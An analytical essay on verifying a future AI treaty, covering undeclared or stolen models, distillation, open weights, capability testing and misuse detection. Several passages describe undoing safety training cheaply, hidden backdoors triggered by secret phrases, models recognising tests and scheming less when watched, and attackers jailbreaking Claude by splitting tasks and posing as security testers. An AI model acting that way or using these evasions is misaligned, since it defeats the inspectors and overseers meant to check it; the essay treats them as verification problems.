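A single server can hold all of Kimi K3, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026. Moonshot's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights, most of them stored in about half a byte each. The file takes up about 1.56 terabytes. The card lists a Dell server with Nvidia B300 chips as compatible, and eight B300s have 2.3 terabytes of memory.

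If a B300 counts as 2.5 H100s, as a B200 does, the server equals about 20 H100s. The forbidden 90-day run would take 1,600 times as many. MIRI's draft treaty would barely cover the server, because it requires registration above 16 H100-equivalents. The plan by Baker and colleagues would not cover it, because that plan applies only to work that uses thousands of chips for months.

Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its weights for each token, at about two operations per weight, so one token takes about 2.1 × 10¹¹ FLOP. At a tenth of their peak rate, the eight chips could produce

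20 × 10¹⁵ × 0.1 ÷ (2.1 × 10¹¹) ≈ 9,500 tokens a second,

or about 820 million a day. If each user's AI agents wrote a million tokens a day, the server could support about 800 people. A service with millions of users would need a large data center, which inspectors have a fair chance of finding. They have little chance of finding a copy that serves one government office.

### Four kinds of undeclared model

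The evidence available to an inspector depends on how the model came to be undeclared:

| Case | Chips involved | What an inspector could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in secret | 32,000 H100s for 90 days, for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP | Missing chips, unexplained power use, purchases, chip time that declared work doesn't fill |
| Kept for internal use by a known company | The company's own, at declared sites | Computation with no customers behind it, and what employees say |
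| Stolen or leaked | About 20 H100-equivalents to run a model like Kimi K3 | The transfer, if someone monitors outgoing data |
| Permitted, then altered | Sometimes only one | Changed weights, if the model runs at a declared site |

A secret training run leaves the most evidence, but mostly while it is under way. Afterwards, the chips can return to lawful work. The run may also be smaller than the table suggests. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. About 1,900 H100s could do that much computation in 90 days.

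**Internal models.** The leading laboratories have stronger models than the ones they release. For example, Epoch AI's database includes an unreleased "AI co-mathematician" from Google DeepMind. According to a Korean forum summary, *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights. A version made before the removal scored 90.5% on the company's own test of exploiting software flaws, while the public version scored 81.0%.

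A treaty that applied only when a company releases a model would miss unreleased versions. At a declared site, inspectors could find them by accounting for chip time and checking records from network recording devices. Employees are another good source of information, because a model that speeds up research is useful only if many of them work with it.

The treaty would also have to define when a file counts as a separate model. In the earlier example, a 90-day run produced 10,000 checkpoints. Each is a working model, and the last few hundred would be almost equally capable. Inspectors would learn very little from registering them all, so it would make more sense to require the company to declare any version it uses for real work.

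**Altered models.** The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, about two months after GLM-5.2. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the company said that "every gain comes from post-training", meaning further training of the same base model. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the new version became the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber abilities. An inspector who had approved GLM-5.2 would have had to test GLM-5.3 as well.

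A company may spend heavily on training a model to refuse harmful requests, but removing those refusals can cost very little. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) did so with one chip and less than $200 (*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*).

Inspectors can record a hash of the approved weights and later compare it with a hash of the weights in use. But honest operators update their models often, so a different hash shows that the weights changed, but not whether the change was harmful. Inspectors also have nothing to compare on an undeclared server.

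### Theft and leaks

Leaks have happened with weaker models. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted them online. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked a version of one of the company's models. In both cases the developer had already shared the weights with outsiders. A frontier laboratory can restrict access much more tightly, but its opponents may include foreign intelligence services. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) identifies 38 ways to attack a laboratory's weights and estimates that protecting them against the most capable states would take years of work.

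Scher and Thiergart propose keeping a model's weights in the data center where the developer trained it, or in a few monitored places. Inspectors would then know where every copy runs. They estimate that this would take one to five years to develop. The security would have to protect the weights from the operator's own government as well as from outside thieves, so the other parties to the treaty would need a role in it.

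Limiting how much data leaves the building could help, because weights are much larger than the text a model produces. If a token takes about four bytes, the Kimi K3 server's answers amount to 38 kilobytes a second, and sending out the weights at that rate would take more than a year. The limit protects less at larger sites. A thousand such servers would send 38 megabytes a second, enough to send out the weights in about 11 hours. A large commercial site would therefore also need checks on what the outgoing data contains.

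If a model is stolen and a foreign company later offers a suspiciously similar service, inspectors can put the same questions to both models and compare the probabilities of the words in their answers. They can't do this if an agency uses the stolen model only on its own network. They would also have trouble telling whether a reported theft was really a deliberate transfer to an ally.

### Why nobody can prove deletion

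If a treaty requires a state to delete a prohibited model, its claim of having done so would be false if even one forgotten backup remained on a storage device anywhere in the world.

Production records are more useful for finding hidden nuclear weapons than for finding hidden copies of a model. After South Africa announced in 1993 that it had dismantled its nuclear weapons, the IAEA compared the records of the country's enrichment plant with the uranium that remained. If a bomb had been missing, its uranium would have been missing from the total. Inspectors can also identify the model that a training run produced, but they can't use the run's records to set an upper limit on how many copies someone made.

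Inspectors can show something narrower, which is that a particular memory no longer holds the model. Perito and Tsudik (2010) described a method for small devices in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*. Applied to a server, it would work as follows:

1. The inspector sends as much random data as the memory can hold. Nobody can compress random data, so the server has to overwrite everything else to store it.
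2. The inspector then sends a new key and asks for a short value that the server can calculate only from the key and all of the random data.
3. If the answer is correct, the memory holds the random data and has no room for anything else.

Filling the 2.3 terabytes of chip memory in the Kimi K3 server with random data would take 23 seconds at 100 gigabytes a second. The inspector would also have to fill the server's ordinary memory and drives. The proof works only if the inspector knows the server's true capacity and has cut its connections. Otherwise, the server could keep the weights on an undeclared drive, or store the random data on another machine, and still pass.

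Erasing a cluster's memory and drives can't show that no copy of a model exists elsewhere. It is more useful for the trusted clusters that re-run parts of a training run. If such a cluster has had no outside connection since the developer's files arrived, erasing it assures the developer that the inspector hasn't kept the weights.

For the same reason, inspectors could verify that a model had been deleted only if they had started monitoring it long before. If they had guarded the only site with the weights since training began, and nothing had left it, they could erase its storage and be fairly confident that no copy remained. Scher and Thiergart mention the alternative of encrypting the weights so that only certain chips can read them. Destroying the keys would then disable every encrypted copy, if nobody had extracted a key or saved an unencrypted version. They also suggest, more speculatively,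 running a small but essential part of the model only in a monitored center. Shutting down that center would stop all the copies, unless someone could reproduce the missing part.

A treaty could instead require a developer to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022) describes cryptographic proofs that a company has removed a person's data by an agreed procedure. Because the company could add the data again, the method also tracks later changes to the training set. But it covers only the model that the company reports, and a copy made before the removal would still have the knowledge. Scher and Thiergart also consider current techniques for removing knowledge insufficient.

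### Distillation

Distillation can transfer a model's abilities out of a laboratory even if its weights stay there. Companies routinely distill their own models, but the practice becomes a verification problem when it gives a model abilities that the developer's declared computation would not have produced.

In December 2025 Anthropic's head of national security told a US Senate subcommittee that Chinese laboratories were using distillation to compensate for a shortage of chips (Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter, and Chhabra called for stricter chip controls in the same testimony. In a joint cybersecurity advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024,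 probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. According to the agencies, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

The advisory contains at least one error. It alleges that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those two came out in August and September 2025. This doesn't refute the wider accusation, but a treaty body would need to see the underlying logs before relying on the advisory.

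SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* collects more specific figures published by Anthropic. SCSP, a Washington think tank, describes them as company allegations that nobody has independently verified. In the largest case, almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba had 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April 22 and June 5, 2026. That is about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than an ordinary busy user might have. A company can detect such a campaign by finding what the accounts have in common, but an inspector who examined a sample of accounts one at a time would probably miss it.

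Evidence of distillation is also hard to find on the receiving side. Ten billion tokens of distilled text would be 0.1% of a training set of 10 trillion tokens, a smaller share than any undisclosed addition that Choi and colleagues tested. If the developer reports the text but not its origin, the inspector has to recognize it as another model's output.

Distillation could greatly reduce the computation needed to train a model, but the size of the effect is uncertain. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.5 scores slightly higher than Grok 4, an American model from July 2025, with about one eighty-sixth of the estimated training computation. Half a year of algorithmic progress at the sixfold annual rate would explain a factor of only about 2.5. Distillation may explain part of the rest, but Epoch AI labels its computation estimate for Grok 4 speculative, and Grok 4's developer may have used its chips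 inefficiently. SCSP also warns that test scores can't show whether gains come from distillation or from a company's own engineering.

A company is best placed to notice when someone is copying its model. The three agencies recommend that American companies look for unusual accounts, share what they find with each other, and subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected distillers. A treaty could require companies to report large campaigns to the inspector. But Chinese developers reach American models through relay services that hide who is asking, and SCSP notes that using a relay doesn't prove that a customer is distilling.

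### Open weights

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, which is lawful almost everywhere. Moonshot did so with Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). After that, no inspector could list everyone who had a copy.

Open models are now a few months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared scores on a combined index of abilities. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model released 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. In Epoch AI's data, open models lagged by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well overall as a closed model from six months earlier.

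The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for earlier open models. Barry's newer figure for GLM-5.3 is six to seven months, so the lag may not have shrunk further.

A single figure for the lag hides large differences between tasks. According to the Korean summary, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of work in a computer terminal, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%. On a test of difficult academic questions without tools, it scored 39.4%, compared with 65.8% for a commercial model. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the real lag behind the frontier is longer.

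Open models lag only a short time behind closed ones, so a treaty that limited only closed models would soon lose much of its value. If governments froze the best closed models at their present level and open models caught up at the usual pace, anyone with suitable hardware could run models with similar abilities by about mid-2027. The treaty would therefore also have to cover the publication of weights. For models that are already public, it could only limit large-scale use.

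Developers can make an open release safer by leaving out dangerous material, as Moonshot did, but the 81.0% score shows that much of the ability remained. Safeguards that teach a model to refuse are even weaker because users can remove them, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out.

### What testing a declared model can show

When a developer declares a model, inspectors can test it for prohibited abilities. If the model finds and exploits a flaw in a realistic computer system, for example, that is strong evidence that it has that ability. A failed test is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because the tester may have prompted it badly or the developer may have trained it to fail.

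Inspectors can reduce the doubt by briefly training the model on the task before testing it again. That requires access to the weights, which few developers would give a foreign official. Scher and Thiergart suggest rival states might jointly build an AI system to do this work and report only the result, if they could make one that both trusted. Scher and Thiergart don't think current tests can establish how a model is inclined to behave, especially when its developer may have tampered with it.

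Tests also apply only to the version that inspectors have. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop cyberattacks and block fewer sensitive biological questions than the safeguards of the American models CAISI compared it with. CAISI's findings about abilities apply to every exact copy of GLM-5.2, but altered copies could be more capable, and its findings about safeguards are weak evidence about a retrained copy.

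No number of questions can rule out every hidden behavior. A developer could train a model to drop its restrictions when a prompt contains a secret phrase of ten tokens. Kimi K3 has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, which allows about 10⁵² such phrases, too many to try.

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) proved a stronger result for classifiers in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. Classifiers sort inputs into categories, for example by marking loan applications "approve" or "reject". A dishonest developer can build in a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. When an input contains a valid signature, the classifier gives the answer the developer wants. A tester who can only submit inputs and see the answers would have to forge a signature to find such an input, and modern cryptography relies on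 this being practically impossible.

An inspector who can read the weights might notice the part that checks signatures. But for certain simple kinds of model, Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a backdoor that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, an inspector could not find even with full access to the weights and training data. They did not prove this for large language models, and their result is not evidence that any developer has built such a backdoor.

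In the second construction, the developer follows the normal training procedure and manipulates only the random numbers. An inspector could block this by controlling those numbers, for example by calculating them from hashes of the training data, as Choi and colleagues require. So if a treaty has to exclude hidden behavior, inspectors will need to test the model and also verify how the developer trained it.

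Another problem is that models can often tell when they are being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to judge which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for humans. Much more capable models have appeared since.

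A model's ability to recognize tests can affect the results. Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert rule-breaking, and the rate of such rule-breaking in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4% (*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*). But the models broke the rules less when they believed they were being tested, so part of the improvement may have come from recognizing the tests.

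Inspectors could make their tests more realistic by replaying real customer requests. That should give a better picture of ordinary behavior, but inspectors may have no real examples of the rare and dangerous requests that matter most to a treaty.

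## Detecting prohibited uses

Tests of a declared model show what it can do, but a treaty may also restrict what people do with it. A permitted use and a prohibited one can involve the same chips, model and text, and differ only in purpose. To prepare a better vaccine, a researcher might ask a model how a virus could change to escape existing ones. Someone designing a weapon could send the same prompt and get the same answer. Similarly, a request to find a flaw in a program can come from an engineer who will patch it or a thief who will exploit it.

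Harack and colleagues give four reasons why use is generally harder to regulate than development. People use models in many places, on many kinds of equipment and for many purposes. Checking use exposes more private and security-sensitive information than checking training does. Even a little use might help someone create a biological or cyber weapon, so inspectors would have to examine a large share of all use. Finally, most methods of confirming a model's answers were many times slower than producing them. The first three obstacles remain, but the last has shrunk since July 2025 because the DiFR method takes less computing time than generating the answer.

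### How the Chemical Weapons Convention bans a purpose

Chemical weapons negotiators faced a similar problem. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, but it also killed people in Syria's civil war. A treaty could hardly ban chlorine, so the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bases its ban on purpose. Under Article II, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains that the rule applies whether or not the chemical is on the convention's lists, so it covered the Novichok nerve agents before governments added them to the lists in 2019.

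Inspectors can often tell whether a quantity makes sense, even though they can't observe intent. A waterworks needs chlorine, but inspectors would have reason to question a small office that stored 20 tonnes of it.

The lists, called schedules, tell inspectors where to look first:

- **Schedule 1** contains nerve agents and other chemicals with few lawful uses. A state may hold at most one tonne of them in total.
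- **Schedule 2** contains chemicals with modest commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol, which goes into some inks and can also be turned into mustard gas.
- **Schedule 3** contains chemicals that industry makes in large amounts, such as phosgene, a First World War weapon that factories now use to make plastics.

Further rules cover other chemical plants that could switch to making weapons. DESNZ, the department that implements the convention in the UK, says the government submits detailed declarations each year about sites that work with certain chemicals, and that inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit some of the sites to check. The OPCW planned 200 industry inspections worldwide in each of 2024 and 2025.

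Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can request a challenge inspection at any site on another's territory, declared or not. The accused state has no right to refuse, although it can insist on managed access. The OPCW's council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours.

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. According to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), governments have also never used the convention's procedure for investigating an alleged chemical attack. Instead, they have asked for improvised missions in countries including Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The organization says negotiators designed the formal procedures for a different security environment. Preparations are also incomplete, since 51 member states had not said by May 2025 where an inspection team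 should enter the country.

The threat of a challenge inspection may have deterred some violations, which wouldn't appear in the record. But a government that requests one has to reveal some of what it knows, and looks foolish if inspectors find nothing. The United States and China would have the same reasons to hesitate under an AI treaty, so negotiators shouldn't assume either would use a right to inspect suspicious sites.

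Syria also shows how much a declaration can leave out. It joined the convention in 2013 and declared its stockpile under close international attention. The OPCW learned of undeclared items at another location only in August 2025, after the Assad government had fallen, when some of Syria's former chemical weapons experts disclosed them. The OPCW (2026) reported that some of the items could count as chemical weapons that Syria should have declared.

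### An equivalent for AI

An AI treaty could copy this structure. It would ban using any model, whatever its size, to develop weapons of mass destruction or to attack another country's hospitals or power grid. Instead of schedules, it would list sensitive kinds of request, such as those about making viruses more transmissible. Companies that run models for others would file declarations, and a state could challenge another to produce the records of a particular account or period.

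Verifiers would check whether a pattern of model use fits its purpose, much as they check whether a quantity of a chemical does. Asking 400 questions about one family of viruses looks normal for a vaccine laboratory but not for a shipping company. However, the comparison with chemicals fails on the most important point, which is how much a weapon requires. A militarily useful chemical arsenal takes tonnes of material, while a weapons project may need only a few hundred exchanges with a model, far fewer than many lawful users send.

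Timing is another difference. In a challenge inspection, the accused state can wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country before letting them into the site. Chemicals often leave residues that survive such a delay, but a data center operator could replace one model with another in minutes. A challenge would therefore be worthless unless the operator had already stored records that it couldn't change.

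### What providers see

A model's provider, the company that runs it for customers, is the only party that routinely sees how people use it. Providers already look for misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes software classifiers that examine users' requests and the model's answers, before or after the answers reach users. Other tools summarize large numbers of conversations so investigators can find patterns without reading each one.

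These patterns sometimes reveal a purpose that no single prompt does. In June 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity over the previous year. It compared their behavior with a standard catalog of attackers' techniques and found that they were using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. Using a flaw to enter a company's network and copy its files is much less ambiguous than asking a model to find the flaw, though the user may still be a security tester whom the company has hired.

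Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on September 10, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, surveillance, work on conventional weapons and biological misuse. Only one case, which concerned distillation, involved the company's strongest models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). That could mean that the safeguards on those models work, or that people who misused them were better at hiding it. Anthropic shared intelligence with the authorities and other companies where it thought this appropriate, but the public waited up to nine months to learn about the operations.

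A case Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 shows the sequence in more detail. In mid-September 2025, the company noticed suspicious activity in its coding tool. It investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it identified them, and warned the targets and the authorities. It concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about thirty organizations and had broken into a few of them. The attackers had divided the work into small tasks that looked harmless individually, and had told the model it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. Anthropic could see every prompt but didn't stop the operation before the group had broken into some of its targets.

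The case has two weaknesses as evidence under a treaty. Outside security researchers complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces that would let others check its account, and China rejects such accusations. The detection also depended on the attackers choosing an American service. If they had used a Chinese company's model on that company's computers, only that company would have had the logs, and it would be in no position to report its own government. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models, AsiaOne reported. Anthropic's logs would not record those attacks.

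### Checking who the customer is

A treaty could require providers to establish who their customers are, as banks must. Harack and colleagues suggest that providers could accept sensitive requests only from particular users, such as vetted security companies, on particular systems, and prove to an inspector that they enforce this limit. Everyone else would get a model that refuses such requests. This handles dual use better than a blanket ban because legitimate users such as vaccine laboratories keep their access.

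Requiring passports only from customers who want sensitive functions would reduce privacy for far fewer people than requiring them from every customer. Journalists and dissidents have good reasons to want the narrower rule.

Identity checks work best against criminals and small groups. A government can supply its agents with genuine passports and registered companies, and the nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba suggest that a determined customer can open many accounts even without official documents. It is also hard to infer a customer's purpose from a verified identity. A military biology institute may do only defensive work, or it may use that work as cover for offensive work, as Soviet laboratories did.

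### Confidential tests on stored exchanges

An inspector who doesn't trust the provider's own reports could test a sample of its records. Harack and colleagues would use much the same procedure as for training runs. The provider commits to a hash of every exchange, the inspector later picks some at random, and software in a facility that both sides trust checks them against the treaty's rules. If only a pass or fail result leaves the facility, customers lose little privacy, although someone has to store their conversations until the check. Armed forces might insist on delaying any check by months, which would give a violator time to finish before being caught.

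Sampling is poorly suited to finding a single violator. Suppose a provider handles a billion exchanges a day, and a weapons designer needs 200 in all. If the inspector samples one exchange in 10,000, the chance of picking at least one of the 200 is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰⁰ ≈ 2%.

Sampling one in 100 exchanges raises the chance of picking at least one from a prohibited use to 87%, but the facility must then process 10 million exchanges a day. That exchange may also look innocent, like the small tasks in the 2025 attack. Software that wrongly flagged one lawful exchange in 10,000 would produce a thousand false alarms a day. Inspectors could sample whole accounts to see patterns across exchanges, but a 1% sample would then have a 1% chance of including any particular user.

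The same method works much better for checking the provider. If a treaty required an agreed filter on every request, and the provider skipped it for 1% of them, a random sample of 300 exchanges would have a 95% chance of including at least one unfiltered request. A rule about what providers must do is therefore much easier to verify than a rule that nobody may misuse a model. Either check works only if the stored records are complete, so inspectors would still have to account for the data center's chip time.

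### Incident reports and private deployments

Governments could also promise to report serious incidents, perhaps over the channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September. A report about an attack on a hospital can leave out patients' names and the contents of the hospital's files, so reporting poses little risk to privacy. But governments don't reliably report bad news about themselves. Harack and colleagues note that states have reported inconsistently during major health emergencies, even though World Health Organization rules require reports. Victims have a stronger motive to report than perpetrators, though they may not know that an attacker used AI, let alone which model.

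Incident reporting is the only one of these checks that can reach someone who runs a model privately:

| Check | What it covers | Privacy cost | Small private deployments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider logs and misuse reports | Customers of a commercial service | High, since software scans every conversation | Not covered, because there is no provider |
| Customer identity rules | People who open accounts or rent chips | Moderate, or low if only sensitive functions require proof | Not covered once the user has the weights and a server |
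| Tests on stored exchanges | Declared data centers that keep complete records | Low if only a pass or fail comes out | Not covered unless the site is declared |
| Incident reporting | Harm that someone notices and traces to AI | Low | Covered, but only after the harm |

Private use takes little equipment. A team of 20 people who each used a million tokens a day would need about a fortieth of the capacity of the server that can run Kimi K3. They could download that model lawfully, and a team that small would have few potential whistleblowers.

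For some weapons, inspectors can look for the materials and facilities needed after the computation. A chemical weapon still needs precursors and a plant, which the OPCW already has the right to inspect. A biological weapon needs a laboratory, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A cyberattack needs no plant or laboratory, so the first outside evidence may be on the victim's computers.

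### Military AI

Armed forces use AI both in data centers and in mobile devices such as drones. Harack and colleagues think that checks in data centers could eventually let a military prove that it follows a rule without revealing anything else, including where its chips are. They are much more pessimistic about mobile devices. They expect "severe political challenges" for detailed rules on AI in weapons, and think such rules could be verified only to a limited degree even after five years of serious effort.

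They examine four things that a state might try to prove about a weapon:

- **The AI can't fire it.** An inspector would study the hardware to confirm that the AI has no access to the trigger. But a computer elsewhere could send the firing signal, provided that the weapon stayed in contact with it.
- **The weapon can't act alone.** Its processor, memory or power supply might be too weak for full autonomy. Showing this would again require the state to reveal the design.
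- **It contains an approved model.** An inspector could compare a fingerprint of the installed model with that of the approved one. The owner could install different software after the inspector leaves, and the hardware that might prevent this doesn't exist yet.
- **Its owner used it lawfully.** The weapon would record its actions and the state would commit to the records at once, but a neutral body would examine them only later, perhaps years after a war.

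The first two approaches seem technically possible, but almost any detail of a weapon's design can help an enemy develop a countermeasure. INF inspectors could count missiles without learning much about their guidance, but an inspector checking an autonomous drone would have to examine the parts its owner most wants to hide. The fourth approach needs no speculative technology and is probably the most realistic, but a state that fears an attack next month gains little from records it may see in ten years. Diplomats have meanwhile turned to softer measures. Under most of these, each state applies its own interpretation of the rules to its own weapons, and outsiders see very little of the process.

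The US-China understanding reached in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, is even softer. The public knows about its military part mainly from Bessent, who described it in two different ways on television the next day. According to AsiaOne, he first said the presidents had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." The second version would allow an autonomous drone to choose its own targets once a person had launched the operation.

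The Chinese account is more general. Xinhua reported Xi's call to keep AI under human control but didn't connect it to weapons. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. As of December 5, neither government had announced a way to verify it. Joe Biden and Xi had affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, also without verification.

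Inspectors would first need a definition of human involvement. Suppose a state's records showed that one officer had approved 400 targets proposed by an AI system in an hour, or one every nine seconds. The state could say that it had complied because a person was involved in every decision. To call this a violation, the other side would need a rule on how long the officer must take, what information the officer must see, or how often officers reject the system's proposals. Each of these would leave a record that inspectors could check if an army were willing to show it.

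## Combining the checks and judging an ambiguous finding

A treaty that covered chips, data centers, know-how, models and uses would depend on many checks, each of which would sometimes fail. Regulating one more item gives inspectors another chance to catch a violator, but may also give the violator another rule to break unnoticed. Which effect is larger depends on whether the violator must get past every check or can choose which one to face.

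### The least-watched route

A state that wants a model the treaty prohibits could train one at a hidden site, train one at a declared site under false records, distill a rival's model or steal the weights. Suppose inspectors would detect these with probabilities of 90%, 80%, 70% and 30%. A state that knows the odds will steal the weights, so the treaty offers a 30% chance of detection, even though the average across the four methods is 67.5%.

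Raising the 30% to 60% would double that figure, while raising the 90% to 99% wouldn't change it. Once the chance of detecting theft passed 70%, the state would switch to distillation, and improving theft detection further would add nothing.

A violator also considers what it would gain from each route. Stolen weights only let a state match the rival it stole from, so a state that wants to overtake that rival may have to train a model, which is more likely to be detected. It may also misjudge the odds of detection if inspectors keep some methods secret. For both reasons, 30% is the pessimistic figure.

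Adding rules can lower the figure further. If the treaty also banned retraining small open models, and inspectors detected only 1% of violations, a state content with such a model would have a 99% chance of escaping detection. The checks on large training runs would work as well as before, but critics could truthfully say that inspectors miss almost all violations of the new rule.

### Several checks on one project

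A hidden training run has to escape several checks at once, because the state must obtain the chips, house and power them, and keep its staff quiet. Suppose chip records have a 50% chance of exposing the run, power and satellite data 50%, and insiders 30%. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one of them exposes it is

1 − (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7) = 82.5%.

AI violations differ greatly in how many checks they face:

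| Violation | What the violator has to get past |
|---|---|
| Training at a hidden site | Chip records, purchases, power and satellite data, insiders |
| Prohibited training at a declared site | Accounting of chip time, re-runs of the records, insiders |
| Distilling a rival's model | The rival's account monitoring, then an audit of the training data |
| Stealing weights | The victim's security, then almost nothing if the thief uses them privately |
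| Retraining or misusing an open model on one server | Almost nothing until someone notices the harm |

Extra checks help most in the first two rows, while the last two give a violator a way around them.

The 82.5% figure also assumes that the checks are independent, and often they aren't. The RAND plan by Baker and colleagues has six "largely independent" layers: security features in chips, network taps, power sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. But according to the plan, whistleblower programs depend on how loyal a violator's accomplices are, and interviews depend on how well those accomplices lie. A state can weaken both by picking and training its staff carefully. Network taps and power sensors may also share a weakness, because both need a trusted cluster to analyze what they record.

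Suppose the violator's security service is equally likely to be excellent or poor. If it is excellent, the three checks on the hidden run have a 10%, 10% and 5% chance of succeeding. If it is poor, they have a 90%, 90% and 55% chance. The averages are still 50%, 50% and 30%, but the chance that at least one check succeeds drops from 82.5% to 61%. If the other two checks succeeded only when the first did, that chance would drop to 50%, and they would add nothing to it.

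The 82.5% is only the chance of an alarm. If inspectors confirm a true alarm 80% of the time, the chance of a confirmed finding is 66%.

### When most alarms are false

Alarms need confirming because lawful sites set them off too. Suppose a country has 10,000 sites with enough power and cooling to hold AI chips, and five of them violate the treaty. A check that catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 2% of lawful sites will flag four or five violators and about 200 innocent sites. The chance that a flagged site is a violator is

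4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 200) ≈ 2%.

The number of alarms wouldn't even show whether the country had any violators. With no violators, the check would still flag about 200 sites, and chance alone would often move that total by 10 or more.

Two more checks of the same quality could help, but the result depends on how inspectors combine them:

| Inspectors flag a site if | Violators flagged, out of 5 | Lawful sites flagged | Share of flagged sites that are violators |
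|---|---|---|---|
| The single check flags it | 4.5 | 200 | 2% |
| Any of three checks flags it | 5.0 | 588 | 1% |
| At least two of three flag it | 4.9 | 12 | 29% |
| All three flag it | 3.6 | 0.1 | 98% |

Acting on any alarm catches nearly every violator but nearly triples the false alarms. Requiring two alarms works much better if the checks' errors are independent, but dual use makes that unlikely. For example, satellite images and meter data would both flag a cryptocurrency mine. The second check should therefore measure something that distinguishes the lawful use from a violation, such as which chips are inside.

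Judging an ambiguous finding usually requires access to the site. If foreign inspectors had 18 visits a year, as under New START, they would need more than 11 years to visit all 204 flagged sites.

### Why a deal can fail although both sides want it

States often refuse the access that would clear them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains how this refusal can prevent an agreement that would leave both sides better off.

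In their model, one state might arm in secret and the other monitors it. For a deal to work, monitoring must make cheating so likely to fail that it isn't worth trying. It must also not reveal so much that the monitoring state would gain more by breaking the deal and exploiting what it had learned. More access makes cheating easier to deter but also reveals more for the monitoring state to exploit. If deterring cheating takes more access than the inspected state can safely give, there is no deal, and both sides pay for an arms race.

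Leaving out the discount for future gains, the condition for deterring secret cheating is

[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance, which the cheater loses if the effort is discovered. G is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapon than after being caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying.

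With S = 10, G = 40 and k = 1, monitoring must detect at least 22% of secret efforts if each has a 10% chance of success per period. If that chance doubles, monitoring must detect at least 63%. A violation that takes less time therefore needs much closer monitoring, which is more likely to require unacceptable access.

Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996, between its two wars with the United States, but it still obstructed inspectors. The office that had concealed the programs also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq therefore had good reason to fear inspections even with no weapons to hide, but senior American officials took its obstruction as evidence of guilt.

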